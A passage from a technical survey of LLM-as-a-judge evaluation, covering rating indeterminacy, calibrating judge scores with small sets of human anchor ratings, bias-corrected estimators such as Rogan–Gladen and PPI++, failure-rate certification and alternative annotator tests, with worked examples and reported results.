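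Cong and colleagues' study used one prompt and only judges that are small by current standards. Fact-checking may be much easier for stronger models, so they may not show the same consistency gap.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

Spearman's correction treats disagreement between people as error around one true value. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many samples have no single correct rating, because the criteria have several valid interpretations. One person may find a long answer helpful for its detail, while another finds it unhelpful because the main point is hard to find, and more careful reading would not resolve their disagreement.

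An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates three reasons why human ratings vary. People interpret the task differently, they make mistakes, and they sometimes have to choose one answer when they consider several reasonable. The model combines these as follows:

observed choices = F × E × considered answers

The considered answers are the sets of options that raters would accept after careful thought. E contains the probabilities of mistakes, and F contains the probabilities of picking each option from a set.

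Suppose 60% of people call a comment toxic and 40% call it not toxic. The two groups might firmly disagree, or everyone might consider both answers reasonable, with 60% happening to pick "toxic". The votes are identical, but a judge that answers "not toxic" contradicts most people in the first case and nobody in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases, even if raters never make mistakes. They propose letting raters select every reasonable answer, or adding an option such as "maybe" with instructions to use it when both answers are reasonable. In simulations, one rating per sample with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

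The choice of judge can depend on how people resolve this ambiguity. Guerdan and colleagues compared five models with human ratings of online comments. The data combined the answers "not toxic" and "hard to say", so they tried different assumptions about how many raters in that combined group would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often a judge and the human raters would make the same decision to allow or remove a comment.

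| Share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | .61 | .06 |
| 20% | .68 | .52 |
| 30% | .55 | .84 |
| 40% | .42 | 1.00 |

Agreement with the majority vote favoured Claude 3.5 Sonnet under every assumption. If the true share were 30%, choosing Claude 3.5 Sonnet would give 34% less agreement on decisions than choosing Mistral Small. The experiment can't show which judge was better, because nobody asked the raters which other answers they would have accepted.

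The same ambiguity affects correlations with average human scores. Collecting more ratings makes the average more reliable, but if people interpret the criterion in two ways, the average will mix the two. A judge that consistently follows one interpretation will still differ from that average, and Spearman's correction will not remove the difference. Asking the same people to rate the same samples again would help identify why their ratings differ, because careless mistakes would mostly change while differences of interpretation would remain.

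## Correcting judge scores with a small set of human ratings

Anchors are samples that both people and the judge have rated, and even a few dozen supply information that judge scores alone cannot. The gap between the average judge score and the average human score sets the zero point, which shows whether a judge is strict by human standards and not just stricter than other judges. The spread of the human scores sets the scale, which is how many human points equal one judge point. If most judges in a panel overrate the same anchor by more than their leniency predicts, they probably share an error. This check requires several human ratings per anchor, because a mistake in a single rating would make all the judges look wrong together.

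### From a constant offset to equipercentile mapping

Suppose people and a judge score five anchors from 0 to 100. The human scores average 60 and the judge's average 40, so the simplest correction adds 20 to every judge score. The human scores are also twice as spread out. Linear equating matches both the average and the spread:

equated score = human mean + (human SD / judge SD) × (judge score − judge mean)

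In this example, the corrected score is 60 + 2 × (judge score − 40). Equipercentile mapping matches the whole distribution by replacing the judge's lowest score with the lowest human score, the judge's second lowest with the second lowest human score, and so on.

| Anchor | Human | Judge | Offset | Linear | Equipercentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
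| C | 50 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| E | 90 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 90 |
| Root mean squared error | | 26.8 | 17.9 | 15.5 | 12.6 |

None of these corrections can put B above C, because they all preserve the judge's order. Equipercentile mapping has the lowest error on these five anchors, but it also fits random variation in the sample, so it needs many anchors to work well on new samples.

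A least-squares line is another option. Its slope is the linear equating slope multiplied by the correlation between judge and human scores, which is .85 here, so the slope falls from 2 to 1.7 and the error from 15.5 to 14.9. The line predicts individual human scores better than linear equating, but its corrected scores are less spread out than the human ones, which matters if the analyst wants to know what share of samples would pass a given mark.

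### Calibration tests on student essays

Sunkavalli tested these corrections on the Portuguese essays from the 12-judge audit. Each of 200 random splits used the anchors to determine the correction and 400 other essays to measure the remaining error. The table gives the average error across the judges, on the 1,000-point scale.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
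| None | 0 | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 |

The first ten anchors gave most of the improvement. The difference between the offset and linear equating was small compared with the variation between splits.

The remaining errors are large. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would have produced an error of about 180 points. That is smaller than the uncorrected judges' errors and not much larger than the corrected judges' errors.

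Sunkavalli attributes the poor equipercentile result to overfitting, but it would probably have occurred without overfitting. The judges' correlations with the human scores averaged .515, so matching the human spread leaves an error of about 180 × √(2 × (1 − .515)), or 177 points, even with unlimited anchors. A least-squares line leaves an error of about 180 × √(1 − .515²), or 154 points. The audit's "linear equating" therefore behaved like a least-squares line, which would explain most of its advantage over equipercentile mapping.

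Amazon's Nova Lite is a severe judge. At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under the human reference but failed under Nova Lite's uncorrected scores. An offset from 100 anchors cut this to 10% but raised false passes from 1% to 16%, so the corrected judge still misclassified 26% of the essays.

Anchors also help when the judge model changes. Calibrating each version on 100 anchors reduced the 133-point drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to an average of 0.1 points, though the error in any one deployment would usually be within 13 points.

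Detecting such a change takes fewer anchors. Sunkavalli compared the old and new versions' scores on the same 20 essays with a paired t-test. The test detected four of the five version changes with a probability of at least .86, and gave false alarms 4% to 6% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays. This check needs no human ratings, but the old version's scores must be saved in case the provider withdraws that version.

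Sunkavalli added all of these tests after registering the study's plan, so they are exploratory. Some of the remaining error may also come from the websites' scores that served as the human reference. In one set of the English essays, uncorrected judges wrongly failed 11% to 86% of all essays when measured against one of the two trained raters, while the other rater wrongly failed 4%.

### Bridge: explaining the gap with measurable features

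An offset treats all samples alike, but a judge may be too harsh on long answers and too generous to ones with bold text. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, introduce a model called Bridge that can correct for such differences. It assumes that each sample has a latent human preference, Z_human, which also influences the judge:

Z_judge = β × Z_human + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

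The x values are measurable features, such as length, and each γ is how much more or less credit the judge gives for a feature than people do. People and the judge have separate cutpoints for turning Z into a score, as in the ordered-logistic models described earlier.

Neither Z is directly observable. Maia Polo and colleagues fit the model with what they call the logit trick:

1. Obtain the judge's probability of giving each possible score, either from the model's output probabilities or by running it many times and counting.
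2. Find the values of Z_judge and the judge's cutpoints that best reproduce those probabilities. For a yes-or-no verdict, Z_judge is simply the log-odds of "yes".
3. Use Z_judge and the features to predict the human ratings of the anchors with an ordinal logistic regression. This gives β, the γ values and the human cutpoints.

For example, suppose a judge approves two answers with probability .73, so Z_judge is 1 for both. Let β be 1, the human cutpoint 0.5, and the γ for length −0.5, which means the judge underrates longer answers. The first answer has average length, so Z_human is 1 and a person would approve it with probability .62. The second is two standard deviations longer, so Z_human is 2 and the probability is .82.

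Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on rated answers from BigGen Bench and paired answers from Chatbot Arena. They fitted it to 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 human labels. They left out features because small anchor sets make the γ values hard to estimate. Averaged over the judges, Bridge consistently beat the raw judge probabilities on accuracy, calibration and cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. It matched or beat an ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities, with the clearest advantage on BigGen Bench. Without features, Bridge preserves the judge's ordering of the samples when β is positive, so these gains came from converting the judge's scores into better probabilities.

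Maia Polo and colleagues also estimated the γ values on the full datasets. On Chatbot Arena, all six judges gave bold text more credit than people did. The γ for length was negative for every judge on both datasets, from −0.39 to −0.83 on BigGen Bench and from −0.54 to −2.05 on Chatbot Arena. They conclude that judges favour shorter answers than people do, contrary to the usual view that judges favour long ones.

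A negative γ could also arise because Bridge has no term for judge errors unrelated to the features. Suppose longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5 between length and quality. Suppose also that the judge values length exactly as people do, but makes unrelated errors with a variance of 0.75, compared with 1 for quality. Among answers with the same judge score, the longer ones will then tend to be better, and the estimated γ for length will be about −0.5 when it should be 0. The correction can still improve predictions, but a negative γ doesn't establish that the judge penalises length.

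### Correcting an average

Many evaluations need only a system's average score. Suppose 60% of a system's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones. The judge will accept .60 × .90 + .40 × .30, or 66%, of all answers, which overstates the system's accuracy by 6 percentage points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that studies usually report such biased averages without a confidence interval.

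The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests, reverses the calculation:

corrected average = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

This gives (.66 − .30)/(.90 − .30) = .60. The analyst estimates both acceptance rates from the anchors. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimated rates.

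Prediction-powered inference (PPI) instead estimates the judge's average error on the anchors and subtracts it. A refined version, PPI++, adds a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average on anchors + λ × (judge average on other samples − judge average on anchors)

Suppose people accept 57 of 100 anchors, and the judge accepts 64 of the same anchors and 66% of 10,000 other answers. With λ = 1, which is ordinary PPI, the estimate is .57 + (.66 − .64) = .59. With λ = 0, the estimate is just the human average, .57. The analyst chooses λ to minimise the estimate's variance, so a poor judge has little influence.

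How much the judge's scores help depends on the correlation, r, between its verdicts and the human ones. With plenty of judge scores, PPI++ with m human labels gives an estimate about as precise as m/(1 − r²) human labels would give alone. In the example, r is .62, so 100 labels with PPI++ give the precision of about 163 without it.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI++ is as precise as any standard estimator can be for yes-or-no verdicts in large samples, and that Rogan–Gladen is the least precise of the corrections they compare. For scores on a longer scale, they recommend a more flexible version that replaces each judge score with the average human rating of the anchors that received that score, then corrects for any remaining error on the anchors.

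The tests of these methods used Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each test used human labels for a random 10% of its 414 to 494 comparisons, and the random draw was repeated 1,000 times. The 90% intervals should have contained the true win rate 90% of the time.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
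| Raw judge average | As low as 0% | – |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 0.76–0.96 |
| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 0.27–0.30 |

The correction removed the bias, but the judges seem to have added no precision. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The lack of added precision is unsurprising because J was only 0.14 to 0.46, and anchors can correct a weak judge's bias without making its scores more informative.

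### Certifying that a failure rate is low enough

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses anchors to decide whether a whole system passes or fails. Suppose a system must have a failure rate below 25%, and the judge flags 80% of failures and 10% of acceptable answers. If the failure rate were exactly 25%, the judge would flag .25 × .80 + .75 × .10, or 27.5%, of all answers. The test certifies the system only if the judge flags fewer than 27.5% by a margin that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The margin is set so that an unsafe system has about a 5% chance of passing.

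The table applies the method to 10,000 judge verdicts and 100 human labels, 25 of them failures. It converts each cutoff back into an estimated true failure rate, so a safe system passes more easily when the figure is higher.

| Evidence | Estimated failure rate needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | Below 17.9% |
| Judge that wrongly flags 10% | Below 17.2% |
| Judge that wrongly flags 5% | Below 18.9% |
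| Judge that wrongly flags 10%, with its error rates known exactly | Below 24.0% |

Using the judge that wrongly flags 10% makes the test slightly worse than ignoring the judge. Almost all of this shortfall comes from estimating the judge's error rates on 100 samples, an effect Feng and colleagues call the "oracle gap". In their experiments on toxic comments and chatbot safety, the method beat human labels alone when the judge was good, but PPI usually had more power. They accept the lower power because their method explicitly reports the judge's error rates, which helps when choosing a judge.

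### Correcting one sample's score

Correcting the average does not correct the individual scores. In the example with a 66% acceptance rate, about 18% of the accepted answers are incorrect and about 18% of the rejected ones are correct. More anchors would make the estimate of the system's accuracy more precise, but would not change these two percentages. For a single answer, the analyst can only replace "accepted" with "82% likely to be correct". A better estimate requires more information about that answer, such as features in Bridge, a second judge or a human rating.

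The essay audit has the same limit. An offset can bring a judge's average very close to the human average, but with 100 anchors the typical error for one essay was still 160 points. A team comparing two systems may be able to accept that error, but it is too large for grading individual students, who could fail because of it.

### The alternative annotator test

Researchers sometimes want to know whether a judge can replace a human rater altogether. The alternative annotator test, from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, requires at least three people and usually 50 to 100 samples:

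1. Set one person aside. For each sample, check whether the judge or that person agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
2. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge.
3. Test whether the judge's rate is significantly above the person's rate minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost.
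4. Repeat for every person, with a correction for multiple tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The choice of ε can change the result. Suppose the judge agrees better with the other raters on 20 of 100 samples, the person does on 25, and they tie on 55. Counting ties for both, the judge's rate is .75 and the person's is .80. Despite its lower rate, the judge counts as beating this person if ε is 0.2 (p ≈ .01, before correction), but not if ε is 0.1 (p ≈ .23).

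On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed under some prompt. None passed on SummEval with a plain prompt, but two did with four worked examples in the prompt.

The test requires the same people to rate all the samples, which is rare in crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per sample, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the human alpha is .60, disagreement is .40 and may rise to .44, so alpha with the judge included must stay above .56 after allowing for sampling error.

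Eighteen judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, were tested on 20 datasets and passed in 35% of the 201 combinations. The pass rate rose to 47% when each judge used its best prompt, although choosing the prompt by its result favours the judge. Every judge passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on the Measuring Hate Speech data. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because below about 0.1 even random answers can pass.

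Both tests compare the judge with one typical rater, but in practice a judge often replaces the whole panel. Averaging a panel's ratings partly cancels individual raters' errors, but a single judge's bias affects every sample. A judge that passes either test may therefore still need its average score corrected.

### When anchors mislead

A correction estimated from anchors applies only to samples like those anchors. Sunkavalli found that judges' severity relative to human raters shifted by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores between the Portuguese and English essays. The language, rubric and type of essay all changed at once, so the cause is unclear, but an offset from one set would have been badly wrong for the other. A new judge version also invalidates the old correction, but the analyst can reuse the human ratings and only has to run the new version on the same anchors.

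Unrepresentative sampling is harder to notice. Suppose the anchors in the earlier example come from a system that is 60% accurate, and the judge overestimates its accuracy by 6 percentage points. The analyst then uses these anchors to correct the judge's score for a system that is 30% accurate. The judge accepts 48% of the second system's answers, so ordinary PPI subtracts 6 points, giving 42%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 30% because the judge accepts correct answers at the same rate for both systems, and also accepts incorrect answers at the same rate for both.

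Those rates can also differ between systems, and then Rogan–Gladen fails badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with an answer key. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge and one set of anchors for both systems, Rogan–Gladen estimated that Gemma was 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

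Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system before sharing anchors between them, but similar values don't guarantee an accurate comparison. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was not statistically significant, but the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind although the two systems were almost equal. PPI++ with separate anchors for each system avoided this error on mathematics. On biology, it identified the better system but estimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points, about three times the true value.
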